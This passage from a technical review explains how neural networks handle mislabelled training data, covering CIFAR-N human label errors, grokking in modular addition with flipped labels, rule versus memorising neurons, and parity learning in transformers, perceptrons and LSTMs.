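|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 92.9% | – |
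| Majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker (average of three sets) | 18% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever one exists | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

Human labelling errors lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points at a flip rate of 40% and by 5 points at 9%. Artificial errors lowered it by 6 points and less than 1 point at the same rates. The class-by-class error rates were the same, so the difference comes from which images were mislabelled. Workers tend to mislabel ambiguous images, and Wei and colleagues found that networks fit these errors more readily than random ones. If similar images attract the same mistake, a network can learn the mistake as a feature those images share instead of memorising each example.

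The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where workers chose among a hundred classes and got 40% of the labels wrong. The network reached 55.5% accuracy with human errors and 56.7% with artificial ones. Some of the human errors are debatable. Wei and colleagues show pictures of a man holding a flatfish, which are officially labelled "flatfish" but which workers tended to label "man".

Bathula and Joshi found that human labelling errors affect the gradients in a similar way to random ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on the version of CIFAR-10N with the most errors. Of the hundred images that raised the effective rank most, 94% were mislabelled, compared with 40% of all the images examined. So at least the most extreme human errors behave like exceptions that the network has to fit separately, even if others follow a pattern it can learn.

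### What the curves imply for training on human judgement

Developers train many AI systems on human judgements, which are often mistaken, and people disagree about what Rolnick's curves imply for this practice. Optimists point out that networks learned to classify digits when 89% of the labels were wrong, and human judges are rarely wrong that often. The judges' errors do not have to be perfectly random either, since the skewed noise did little harm while the true label was still slightly more common than any wrong one. On this view, developers can collect more judgements and let the errors cancel, without having to find the mistakes.

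The opposing argument is that human errors do not cancel as the experiment assumes. The noise that Rolnick and colleagues added could depend on an image's class but not on the individual image, and they explicitly excluded errors chosen by an adversary. People tend to make the same mistakes on similar images. If most people mislabel some type of image, the wrong label is the most common one for that type, however low the average error rate is. More data then teaches the network the mistake more reliably. Angluin and Laird's two-item example shows the same effect.

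Rolnick and colleagues measured accuracy against clean labels, and point out that anyone who trains on noisy data still needs a test set vetted by experts. If the same people label the training and test sets, a network that has learned the mistakes they make in both will score well on each.

The CIFAR-N results give each side some support. A network trained on the worst human labels, only 60% of which were right, classified 78% of unseen images correctly. Methods designed for noisy labels did better still. One of them, DivideMix, treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled. It reached 92.6% on the same data, against 95.4% with the original labels. Most of the human errors in CIFAR-10N were therefore inconsistent enough for an algorithm to work around them without being told which labels were wrong.

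With the majority-vote labels, however, standard training produced a network with 87.8% accuracy, lower than the 91% accuracy of its labels. The same network had reached 92% with artificial errors at the same rate, so it was capable of doing better. In CIFAR-100N, the workers' most common label for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong. The condition behind Rolnick's curves, that the correct label is the most common one, therefore fails for these classes, and collecting more labels from similar workers would not restore it.

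## Modular addition with wrong answers

In modular addition, researchers can check whether a network has learned the rule even when its answers are wrong, because the rule is one line of arithmetic and they know what it looks like in the network's weights. With images, researchers can only look for indirect evidence of a feature, because nobody can write down the feature that lets a network recognise, for example, a truck.

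Adding modulo 97 means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. With numbers from 0 to 96 there are 9,409 pairs and 97 possible answers. A researcher trains the network on a random share of the pairs and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 60 comes after 59.

### Fitting first, generalising later

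In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind. In one run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 fitted its training set within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on unseen pairs barely improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect. The paper calls this late generalisation grokking.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a table that combines permutations of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the entries used for training, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. The time to fit the training set hardly changed.

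Power and colleagues also ran an early test in which they replaced the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations with answers taken from other equations. The networks still fitted every training label, and took about as long to do so as with correct answers. Up to 1,000 wrong answers had little effect on generalisation, while larger numbers narrowed the range of training set sizes at which the networks generalised.

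### How waves add numbers

Addition modulo 97 can be represented as rotation on a dial with 97 marks. Each number stands for an angle, so adding two numbers adds their angles. Going past the top of the dial subtracts a full turn, just as taking the remainder subtracts 97. The dial still works if adding 1 moves the pointer f marks instead of one. The number f is the dial's frequency, because the cosine of the angle goes through f full waves as the number runs through all 97 values.

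Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, describe how a network with one hidden layer can use such dials. Each hidden unit, or neuron, adds a weight for the first number a to a weight for the second number b, squares the sum, and passes the result to all 97 outputs through another set of weights. The output with the highest value is the network's answer. Andrey Gromov, one of the team, had earlier derived weights that solve the task. Up to a constant factor, a neuron of frequency f has the weights

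cos(2πfa/p + φ) for the first number a,

cos(2πfb/p + ψ) for the second number b,

cos(2πfc/p + φ + ψ) for each possible answer c,

where p is 97 and the starting angles φ and ψ are random.

Squaring the sum of the first two produces several terms, including the cosine of their angles added together. Multiplying that term by the output weight gives a sum that includes ½cos(2πf(a+b−c)/p), in which the starting angles have cancelled. This expression is largest when c is the right answer, whatever the frequency. For a wrong answer its value varies with the frequency, so the contributions of neurons with different frequencies largely cancel. The other terms keep their random starting angles, so they also cancel if there are enough neurons. The neurons can therefore add together, although no single neuron can add alone. Trained networks that generalise learn approximately these weights.

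### When the rule costs less than memorising

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking by the size of the weights that each solution needs. Their networks train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, while the training loss favours larger weights because they make right answers more confident. A solution that produces confident answers from small weights therefore has an advantage. Memorising is quick to learn but needs larger weights with each further example, whereas the rule is slower to learn but needs weights of the same size for 5,000 examples as for 500. The network memorises first, then shifts to the rule as the rule develops, because the rule achieves the same fit with smaller weights.

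On a very small training set, memorising takes smaller weights than the rule does, and the network never switches to the rule. The two take equally large weights at what Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. This corresponds to the switching size in the description-length argument, with the size of the weights in place of the number of bits.

They measured the size of the weights needed for memorising and for using the waves separately, in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on completely random labels could only memorise, and they needed larger weights to reach a given level of confidence as the dataset grew. Networks that relied almost entirely on the waves did not need larger weights as the dataset grew. Both measurements varied considerably with the random starting weights. They also used their argument to predict an effect that nobody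 had reported, which they named ungrokking. A network that had learned the rule from the full table lost it when training continued on a small enough part of the table, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from perfect to nearly zero.

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu et al., 2024) reports results for the same task with clean labels. A one-layer transformer trained on 1,000 or 1,500 pairs did not reach 50% accuracy on unseen pairs. With about 2,000 pairs, or 16% of the addition table, it reached 100% after about 3,500 steps. With larger training sets it took 500 steps, about as long as it took to fit the training labels.

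The same argument extends to flipped labels. The rule alone no longer fits the training set, so the network must either memorise everything or learn the rule and memorise only the exceptions. The second option avoids memorising the clean examples. If every example is equally hard to memorise, this option becomes more efficient once the number of clean examples reaches the critical size for clean data. The training set size at which the network switches to the rule therefore grows as 1/(1−η), where η is the flip rate. A flip rate of 80% would multiply it by five. The description-length calculation gave a factor of about ten for 113 classes, because it also counts the information needed to record which examples are the exceptions.

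### Mapping noise against data

Doshi and colleagues measured how the outcome depends on the amount of training data and the share of it that is relabelled. They trained two-layer networks with 500 squaring neurons on addition modulo 97, using between 10% and 90% of the addition table and relabelling between none and 90% of the training pairs. The new labels stayed the same throughout training, which lasted 2,000 steps, each on the whole training set. The new labels were drawn from all 97 answers, including the correct one, so relabelling 35% of the pairs gives a flip rate of 34.6%.

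The researchers sorted the results into phases, using 90% accuracy as the main threshold. In the table, ξ is the share of labels they replaced.

| Phase | Accuracy on the given training labels | Accuracy on unseen pairs | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 90% or more | 90% or more | Uses the rule and memorises the flips |
| Partial inversion | Below 90%, but at least 105% − ξ | 90% or more | Uses the rule and memorises some flips |
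| Full inversion | Below 105% − ξ | 90% or more | Uses the rule and ignores the flips |
| Memorisation | 90% or more | Below 90% | Fits the training set without generalising |
| Forgetting or confusion | Below 90% | Below 90% | Does neither well |

In the unusual case called "inversion", a network scores higher on unseen pairs than on its training labels. This happens because the network gives the true answers to training pairs with flipped labels, and those answers count as errors.

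In one set of runs, the phase a network ended in depended on its weight decay. The networks trained on half of the addition table, with 35% of the labels replaced. Without weight decay, a network ended in coexistence, answering unseen pairs almost perfectly while reproducing nearly all the wrong answers. At a weight decay of 5 it memorised only some of the wrong answers, and at 15 it ignored them. With regularisation such as weight decay, a network can also first fit every training label and learn the rule, then drop the wrong answers, so that its training accuracy falls abruptly from 100% to the share of clean labels.

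At a weight decay of 20, the network again learned the rule and ignored the flipped labels, but its weights then kept shrinking until it could no longer answer any problem. Doshi and colleagues call this forgetting. It occurred only in networks that had already generalised, and only with training methods that adapt their step size, such as Adam. Confusion can result from dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. Dropout can leave so few neurons working that the network neither learns the rule nor has room to memorise the labels.

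The thresholds leave two distinctions unclear. When 10% of the labels are wrong, a network that fits none of the wrong labels still scores about 90% in training, so it can meet the definitions of both coexistence and full inversion. "Memorisation" also covers every network that fits its training labels and scores below 90% on unseen pairs, including one that has learned much of the rule but makes errors because of the wrong labels.

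### What moves the boundary

The maps of Doshi and colleagues show a sloping boundary between memorisation and coexistence, as the earlier argument suggests. A network needs a larger share of the table to generalise when more of the labels are wrong. With half of the table, or about 4,700 pairs, their network still generalised at a flip rate of 35% without weight decay or dropout.

A network with less data tolerated far less noise. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks of 256 neurons on 30% of the same table, about 2,800 pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs was 93% at a flip rate of 5%, 55% at 10% and 21% at 15%. By the 90% criterion, the boundary for this network lies between 5% and 10%. However, the two networks also differed in their neurons and training loss. Swaroop used ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative sums and leave positive ones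 unchanged, and a cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding more confident answers. Doshi and colleagues used the squared error, and found in further tests that cross-entropy made their networks less robust to flips and more dependent on weight decay.

Weight decay moved the boundary towards smaller training sets, so the networks needed less data at the same noise level. Moderate dropout also made the squaring networks more robust, but did little for ReLU networks, which fell into confusion even at moderate dropout rates.

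The effect of weight decay that Doshi and colleagues found seems to contradict Varma and colleagues. In Varma and colleagues' account, the critical size depends on which solution is more efficient, and stronger weight decay does not change that. Their ungrokking experiments supported this, producing almost identical curves for different strengths of weight decay. But those experiments started from networks that had already learned the rule and continued until accuracy settled. Doshi and colleagues started from random weights and stopped after 2,000 steps, so a network that would have found the rule at step 5,000 counts as memorising on their map. They also included networks with no weight decay, to which the efficiency argument does not directly apply. At least part of the shift they saw is probably due to faster learning rather than a smaller critical size. The same doubt applies to Power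 and colleagues' finding that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings they tried, because they measured this within a fixed 100,000 steps.

With some designs, weight decay determines whether the network generalises at all. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 2,000 neurons, using a smooth relative of the ReLU, on 80% of the table for addition modulo 113, with 10% of the labels replaced. Without weight decay, the network fitted every label and got every unseen pair wrong. Weight decay of 0.0001 produced coexistence, 0.0005 made the network ignore the replaced labels, and 0.001 prevented it from learning. The sequence is similar to that of Doshi and colleagues, but the values are not comparable because the training methods apply weight decay differently.

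### Rule neurons and memorising neurons

Since the rule consists of waves, a neuron that serves it should have weights with one strong frequency. Doshi and colleagues test this with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of weights into waves of different frequencies. If xₖ is the strength of frequency k, their measure, the inverse participation ratio, is

Σ xₖ⁴ / (Σ xₖ²)².

The measure is 1/97 when all 97 components are equally strong and approaches 1 as one component dominates. Each neuron's value is the average over its three sets of weights.

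In the coexistence phase, some neurons were strongly periodic and the rest were not. To find out what each group did, Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time from the network trained on half of the table with 35% of the labels replaced. When they removed the least periodic neurons first, the network gradually stopped reproducing the wrong answers, while its accuracy on clean training pairs and unseen pairs stayed high. When they removed the most periodic neurons first, accuracy on unseen pairs collapsed and accuracy on clean training pairs eventually fell too, but the network kept reproducing the wrong answers for longer.

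Weight decay and dropout shifted neurons from the memorising group to the periodic group. In full inversion, hardly any memorising neurons remained. In partial inversion, removing periodic neurons made the network reproduce more of the wrong labels. The network had therefore memorised more wrong labels than its answers showed, because the output of the periodic neurons had outweighed them.

On a flipped training pair, the network's output has two peaks, one at the given answer and one at the true answer. In coexistence the peak at the given answer is higher, in partial inversion the two are about equal, and in full inversion the peak at the true answer is much higher. A network that reproduces a wrong answer can therefore still have its second-highest output at the true one.

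Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each neuron's output, had a similar effect. The memorising neurons remained, but the network learned to reduce their output and amplify that of the periodic neurons.

### A rule hidden under 80% wrong answers

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used much more label noise in their study of addition modulo 113. Half of the 12,769 pairs were used for training, and every flipped label was wrong. They trained two-layer networks of 17 to 4,097 neurons for 200,000 passes through the data, with several training methods.

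As the number of neurons grew, the error on unseen pairs rose, peaked near the size at which the network could just fit all its training labels, and then fell. This pattern, known as double descent, appeared with the optimisers Adam, AdamW and Muon, and for subtraction and multiplication as well as addition. The error may fall because a network with spare capacity can memorise the wrong answers without disrupting the rule it has learned. Stronger weight decay limits this capacity, and it moved the peak to larger networks.

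ReLU networks kept improving with size over the range tested, while squaring networks stopped improving beyond a certain size. When Doshi and colleagues increased the width from 500 to 5,000, their squaring networks became slightly worse at generalising and their ReLU networks became much better. Liu and Lu suggest that the symmetry of squaring limits how a network can store exceptions.

Even the large ReLU networks failed on unseen pairs at a flip rate of 80%, which leaves about 1,280 clean training pairs. The many-class argument suggests that the rule should still be detectable, since any particular wrong answer is rare. Liu and Lu looked for it in the weights by a method they call frequency filtration:

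1. Take a neuron's 113 output weights, one for each possible answer, and split them into waves with a Fourier transform.
2. Find the strongest frequency and discard all the others.
3. Keep the same frequency in the neuron's two sets of input weights and discard the rest there as well.
4. Repeat this for every neuron, then run the network with the filtered weights and no further training.

The filtered network answered unseen pairs almost perfectly. A second network, built from the discarded frequencies, still reproduced many of the flipped labels but did poorly on unseen pairs. The original network had encoded the rule, but the exceptions it had memorised kept it from answering by that rule. The number of clean pairs is also notable, because the transformer of Zhu and colleagues did not generalise from 1,500 pairs that were all clean. The networks are too different for a strict comparison,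 but a network may need fewer examples to encode a rule than to answer by it.

Swaroop reached the same conclusion independently, replacing all the weights with ideal waves that kept only each neuron's frequency and starting angles.

| Flip rate η | Accuracy of the trained network on unseen pairs | Accuracy after replacing its weights with ideal waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
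| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% |

To test whether the procedure itself supplies the rule by restricting the weights to waves, Swaroop applied it to random weights. Accuracy was about 1%, the same as guessing. The rule also requires the starting angle of the output weights to equal the sum of the two input angles, as in Gromov's solution, and the procedure takes all three angles from the trained network. In neurons with a clearly dominant frequency, the angles met this condition almost perfectly at every flip rate. In a check that involved no filtering, Liu and Lu replaced the ReLUs in a trained network with squaring neurons. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed the same or improved, and the network reproduced fewer flipped labels.

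The objection still limits what the result means in practice, because someone who did not know that the rule consists of waves could not have recovered it this way. Liu and Lu therefore tried to separate the two functions without that knowledge, by ranking neurons by the largest contribution each could make to the output and removing the weakest. This helped when there were few flips, but far less than filtering did. Even filtering the selected neurons did not match filtering the whole network.

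Doshi and colleagues found a cleaner division. In their squaring networks, trained with 35% of the labels replaced, one group of neurons held the rule and another held the exceptions. In Liu and Lu's ReLU networks, many neurons carried part of the rule at one frequency and part of the exceptions at others, so removing a neuron removed some of both. The heavier noise in Liu and Lu's networks probably explains part of the difference, because more label flips in those networks left fewer neurons useful for the rule, and selecting neurons worked best when flips were few. The type of neuron may also matter.

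Some evidence suggests that filtering works beyond two-layer networks. Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the last layer of a transformer trained with some labels flipped. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 77% to 88%, and the share of flipped labels the model reproduced fell from 100% to 37%.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation of why networks still learn the rule despite so much noise. They analysed training while the weights are still small and found that each frequency in a neuron grows nearly independently of the others, at a rate set by how strong it already is in the neuron's other weights. A frequency that starts slightly stronger than the others therefore increases its lead. Labels replaced at random push in no consistent direction, so on average they only weaken this growth, in proportion to their share of the labels. With 80% of the labels replaced, the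 push towards the rule is a fifth as strong but points the same way. Weight decay counteracts this growth, and neurons that grow too slowly shrink to nothing. In their experiments with 10% noise, the growth of the periodic neurons came almost entirely from clean examples.

### Which labels come first

Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on images fit what many examples share before they fit the exceptions. Liu and Lu report the opposite for modular addition. In the first passes through the data, their networks fitted the flipped labels sooner than the clean ones, at every network size they show and with every training method. The gap was wider with fewer flipped labels.

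Wang and colleagues saw the same order in the training loss and traced it to the fact that two different pairs with the same first number never have the same sum. If 60 + 50 gives 13, no other number added to 60 gives 13. A network that begins by linking single input numbers to answers therefore can't use one clean pair to help fit another. But if the network trains on the whole table, a flipped pair shares its label and one of its numbers with about two other training pairs on average. A clean pair has only about 2η such partners, all of them flipped, or 0.2 when 10% of the labels are wrong. Early in training, each such match helps the network fit the examples involved. The advantage of the flipped pairs is proportional to 1−η, which agrees with Liu and Lu's finding that it shrinks as noise increases.

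On this explanation, the order depends on which patterns the network can pick up first. In photographs, these are mostly patterns that clean examples share, whereas in modular addition they are coincidences that favour the wrong answers. The modular addition comparison also differs from the usual one because the network initially memorises the clean answers too. It therefore shows which of the two sets of examples the network memorises faster, not whether memorising comes before learning the rule.

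Liu and Lu argue that the effect extends beyond arithmetic, and offer a more general explanation. They suggest that when each step uses the whole training set, the update can help each flipped example more than each clean one, because there are few flipped examples. Small batches would weaken the effect, since each batch contains different flips. They tested this on MNIST with a three-layer network trained on the whole dataset at once. After the first pass, the network gave 10.9% of the flipped images their wrong label but only 2.9% of the clean images their correct label.

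Those figures do not show memorisation. If a network is wrong on 97.1% of the images and its errors are unrelated to the flips, it will match a random wrong label on one ninth of that share, or 10.8%. The same calculation accounts for the other measurements.

| Flip rate η | Pass | Clean images given their right label | Flipped images given their wrong label | Match expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
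| 5% | 1 | 2.9% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.3% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.9% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.1% | 5.7% | 5.8% |

The small differences are within sampling error. After the correction for chance that Baygorrea and Gomes recommend, the MNIST network shows no sign of having memorised any flipped labels in its first two passes. By the second pass it was learning the clean images quickly, which fits the usual order of learning clean examples before memorising wrong labels. Chance cannot explain the result in modular addition, because a random answer would match the assigned wrong answer, one of 112 possible, less than 1% of the time. The usual order does reverse in modular addition, but the evidence that it reverses on images is weak.

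### How noise delays the switch

The switching time is the step at which a network begins to apply the rule to unseen examples. Liu and Lu found that networks switched later when more labels were flipped, with all three optimisers. Stronger weight decay tended to make the switch earlier with AdamW and Muon, but had no clear effect with Adam.

The most detailed measurements come from a small student study published in a high-school journal, *Investigating the impact of low to moderate level label noise* (Singavarapu, 2025). Singavarapu trained 155 networks on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, with up to 15% of the labels replaced, and counted the passes through the data until accuracy on unseen pairs came within five percentage points of training accuracy. Even the smallest amounts of noise brought no benefit, and the average rose from 588 passes with clean labels to 949 with 5% of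 the labels replaced, 5,095 with 10% and 12,509 with 15%.

Singavarapu fits an exponential curve in which the time to generalise doubles with every three percentage points of noise. The evidence that noise delays generalisation is convincing, but the evidence for an exponential is weaker. A repeat at 15% noise with the same settings took about 25,000 passes on average, twice as many as in the main experiment, and individual runs varied enormously. With doubled weight decay, the networks needed only 643 passes at 10% noise but failed to generalise within 50,000 at 15%, which looks more like a boundary than a steady exponential.

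A boundary would also explain why so little noise has such a large effect. With 97 classes, replacing 15% of the labels raises the number of examples needed to detect the rule by a factor of only about 1.4, yet the switching time rose more than twentyfold. Power and colleagues found that the time to generalise climbs steeply as the training set shrinks towards the smallest size that works. Flipping labels raises that smallest size, so a network with a fixed amount of data moves closer to the limit and can take much longer to switch, even though it has lost little information about the rule.

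A network's answers can also switch long after the rule begins to form. Swaroop applied the ideal-wave procedure to networks at the moment they first fitted 99% of their training labels. Their own accuracy on unseen pairs was close to zero at every noise level, but the frequencies and angles already in their weights gave 85% accuracy with clean labels and 68% at a flip rate of 30%. These scores somewhat overstate what the networks had learned, since the procedure also evens out the strength of the waves. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths, the scores were between 37% and 63%. Part of the rule was therefore in place by the time the networks had memorised their training sets, and flipped labels delayed its control of the output or, at high rates, prevented it.

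## Parity rules with flipped labels

In modular addition, the wrong labels are spread over about a hundred possible answers, so the right answer is still the most common label even under heavy noise, whereas a parity rule has only two possible answers. The rule gives 1 if an odd number of certain bits in a string are 1, and 0 otherwise. This is addition modulo 2, except that the network must also discover which bits to add. Researchers can make the rule less available by lengthening the string and, separately, less predictive by flipping labels.

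### No reward for a partly right guess

Suppose the strings have four bits and the label depends on the first and third. The string 1100 has a 1 in the first place and a 0 in the third, so its label is 1. The string 1011 has a 1 in both places, so its label is 0.

A learner that looks at one bit at a time cannot predict the label better than chance. Of the eight strings that begin with 1, four have the label 1 and four have the label 0, and the other bits are no more informative. Finding only one of the two bits in the rule does not help either. The parity of the first and second bits, one of which is in the rule, matches the label on exactly 8 of the 16 strings. Only one of the six possible pairs has a parity that correlates with the label.

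If half of the bits matter, the number of possible sets of relevant bits grows from 70 for 8 bits to 12,870 for 16 and 705,432 for 22. Training in small steps works best when a slightly better guess gives a slightly better result, but with parity it gives almost no improvement. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a known result that the number of steps such training needs grows at least as a power of the string's length, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits.

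With 8,000 examples and 40% of the labels flipped, the data still contain plenty of evidence for a 16-bit parity. The right set of input bits agrees with the labels about 18 standard deviations above chance, while the best of the wrong sets would reach about four, so a learner that could test every set would easily find the rule. Specifying the set takes less than 14 bits of information, so the idealised switching size is about 14 examples with clean labels and 470 with 40% flipped. Real networks need thousands of examples even with clean labels, because the right set is hard for them to find. Label noise matters mainly because it affects that search and how easily the network memorises instead.

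### How long a rule can networks learn from clean labels?

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared a multilayer perceptron with a small transformer on parity rules in which half of the bits matter. The perceptron had two hidden layers of 320 units. The transformer processes the bits as a sequence and uses a mechanism called attention to select which positions to combine.

With clean labels and 10,000 training steps, the perceptron reliably learned 16-bit rules from 8,000 examples and 22-bit rules from 80,000. The 8,000 examples cover only about an eighth of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings, so the perceptron had learned the rule and had not just memorised its training examples.

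The transformer's results depended on how long it trained. Paren trained it either for a fixed 10,000 steps or for a number of steps that scaled with the size of the training set, so that it processed each example about 320 times. The table gives the longest rule for which the transformer averaged at least 99% accuracy on unseen strings.

| Training examples | Fixed budget | Scaled budget |
|---|---|---|
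| 2,400 | 14 bits | 14 bits |
| 8,000 | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| 24,000 | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| 80,000 | 10 bits | 18 bits |
| 240,000 | – | 20 bits |
| New examples at every step | 8 bits | – |

Under the fixed budget, more data eventually made the results worse, and training accuracy shows why. On an 18-bit rule with 2,400 examples, the transformer fitted 99.3% of the training labels but got only 53.7% of unseen strings right, so it had memorised the training set. With 80,000 examples it fitted only 50.6% of the training labels, so it had neither learned the rule nor memorised the examples. It had seen each example about 32 times, compared with over 1,000 times in the smaller set.

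The scaled budget removes most of this effect, but the transformer still needed far more data than the perceptron to learn longer rules. The transformer needed a hundred times as many examples to go from 14 to 20 bits, whereas the perceptron needed ten times as many to go from 16 to 22 bits.

Paren argues that varied data slow the transformer even when the number of passes is the same. On a 22-bit rule with the scaled budget, the transformer fitted 90% of the labels in a set of 24,000 but only 77% in a set of 240,000. The larger set is also harder to memorise, which weakens this evidence, and accuracy on unseen strings rose from 60% to 70% with the larger set. With 80,000 examples and the fixed budget, the transformer did best when it trained on only a tenth of the examples for the first 90% of the steps and then on all of them, which is a stronger sign that repetition helps.

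Averages of 60% or 70% probably reflect a mix of runs that learned the whole rule and runs that failed, rather than networks that learned part of it. A parity with even one bit wrong scores 50%, and Paren averaged at least five runs per setting. Across five runs, one success would give an average of 60%, and two would give 70%.

### How flips change what each network learns

Paren then lowered the predictivity of the rule from 100% to 60% in steps of ten points, which corresponds to flip rates from 0 to 40%. The training sets ranged from 2,400 to 80,000 examples, both networks had the scaled budget, and the test labels were clean. To make a label wrong, Paren changed one relevant bit of the input, which switches the count between odd and even, and left the label unchanged. Since all strings are equally likely, the data have the same statistics as data with flipped labels.

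Both networks became less accurate as the flip rate rose, at every training set size. The perceptron did well on long rules with few flips, especially with more data, but often memorised the training set when there were many flips. The transformer was more likely to learn the rule without fitting the flipped labels. More data made this more likely but helped little with long rules. Averaged over the training set sizes, noise reduced the transformer's accuracy relatively less than the perceptron's, while rule length reduced it relatively more.

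A transformer is the better choice for a short rule under heavy noise, and a perceptron for a long rule under light noise, at least with these settings.

For the shortest rules, high accuracy is weak evidence that a network has learned parity. A set of 80,000 examples contains each 12-bit string about 20 times. With 20% of the labels flipped, a table that stored the more common label for each string would get over 99% of clean test labels right without computing parity. Copies of the same string also have conflicting labels, as in the image experiments of Rolnick and colleagues, so no network can fit all the given labels. At 22 bits, 80,000 examples cover less than 2% of the possible strings, so a table would be almost useless.

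### Is the difference due to the architecture?

The two networks differed in much more than architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the perceptron and a third of its learning rate. It trained with weight decay, 10% dropout and a cap on the size of each update, while the perceptron had neither weight decay nor dropout. Paren chose the sizes so that both networks would succeed and fail over a similar range of rules, and says the comparison reflects the architectures together with these choices.

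Regularisation is the most serious of these confounds. Doshi and colleagues found that in modular addition, weight decay and dropout both discourage a network from memorising wrong answers. Some of the transformer's tolerance for noise could come from these settings, which the perceptron lacked. Training the perceptron with the same dropout and weight decay would help to separate their effect from that of the architecture. The learning rate matters less for the effect of data size, since the transformer's results also rose and then fell with more data at the perceptron's learning rate.

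The stopping rule may also have disadvantaged the perceptron. Paren ended a run once the network had fitted 99.99% of its training labels. A perceptron that quickly memorised the set got no further training, so it could not generalise late, as networks do in modular addition. Without weight decay, it might not have generalised even with more training.

### When networks move to the better rule

In a further experiment, Paren gave the networks a choice between two parity rules, each using its own part of the input. One rule always used 8 bits and had a predictivity of 85%. The other used between 6 and 12 bits, and its predictivity ranged from 50%, which is useless, to 100%. Whenever the more predictive rule was wrong, the other was wrong too, so the best strategy was to use the more predictive rule alone.

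When the two rules are close in predictivity, few examples favour the better one. If the variable rule has a predictivity of 90%, the rules disagree on only 5% of examples, or 400 in a training set of 8,000.

With 80,000 examples or more, both networks used the more predictive rule in every combination, even when that rule had 12 bits and the other had 8, but with smaller training sets they did not always do so. The transformer was slightly better at learning the fixed rule when the variable rule was a poor predictor, and the perceptron was slightly better at learning a variable rule that was long but highly predictive. These results also depend on the number of training steps. The perceptron always had 10,000 steps, while the transformer had more steps for larger training sets. When Paren limited the transformer to 10,000 steps, large training sets slowed its learning so much that it learned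 neither rule.

The description-length calculation puts the switch far earlier. A 12-bit rule takes 3.7 more bits to specify than an 8-bit one, but its predictivity is 90% rather than 85%, which saves 0.14 bits per example. It therefore gives the shorter description from the 27th example on. The calculation correctly predicts that more data favours the more predictive rule, but it does not account for how long a network takes to find that rule.

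Another experiment used one perfect rule and five weak ones, each of which was right 60% of the time. The weak rules had 2, 4 or 6 bits and made errors independently of one another, so a majority vote among them would be right 68% of the time. A network could use that vote and memorise the roughly one third of the training set that the vote got wrong, or it could find the perfect rule, which had up to 14 bits.

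After as many as 100,000 steps on 8,000 examples, both networks had fitted about 99.9% of the training labels. They struggled to use the perfect rule when it had 10 bits or more. If the weak rules had only 2 bits, the networks failed only when the perfect rule had 14. The easiest shortcuts were thus the least harmful. (In a 2-bit rule only one bit matters, so a network can read it directly without a search.)

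With new examples at every step, the networks could no longer memorise anything. The perceptron improved in every case, but the transformer often did worse than it had with 8,000 repeated examples and never learned the longest perfect rules. Paren attributes this to the transformer's strong bias towards simple functions.

Paren's hardest dataset had five rules, ranging from a 4-bit rule with a predictivity of 60% to a 12-bit rule that was always right. No network came close to full accuracy. With 8,000 examples, a narrow transformer reached about 78%, far above the best perceptron, because nearly all the perceptrons memorised the training set. A network that used only the third rule, which had 8 bits and a predictivity of 80%, would score about the same as the transformer. With more data, the perceptrons overtook the transformers, which never fitted the training set. The tendency that stops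 a transformer from memorising noise can therefore also leave it using a rule that is only roughly right.

### Transformers and recurrent networks

Bhattamishra and colleagues had already compared transformers with LSTMs and found that transformers can learn parity rules despite flipped labels. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. Each string had 40 bits, only four of which determined the correct label. The training set had 30,000 examples, with 5% to 20% of the labels flipped.

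The transformers labelled unseen strings perfectly, while their accuracy on the given training labels levelled off at 1−η, so they had learned the rule and ignored the flips. In some cases they began to memorise the flipped labels after many more steps. Networks trained on images also generalise first and memorise later. The LSTMs fitted all the training labels, but their accuracy on unseen strings stayed near 50%.

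The LSTMs did equally badly with clean labels, so noise did not cause that failure. A fairer test of noise uses rules that an LSTM can learn from clean labels. Bhattamishra and colleagues made such rules by choosing five relevant bits and giving each of their 32 combinations a random label. On strings shorter than 150 bits, LSTMs learned some of these rules from clean labels, but their accuracy dropped sharply when 10% of the labels were flipped. With 50-bit strings and the same level of noise, the transformers learned all ten rules perfectly, while the LSTMs struggled to get above 75% accuracy.

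This comparison is less open to the objection about regularisation. Bhattamishra and colleagues tuned the depth, width and learning rate of both designs. They also tried dropout and a penalty on large weights in the LSTMs, which then took longer to fit the clean parity labels but still memorised them. With stronger regularisation, the LSTMs could not fit the training data at all. However, the results come from the best configurations in a wide search, so they show what each design can do rather than what it usually does.

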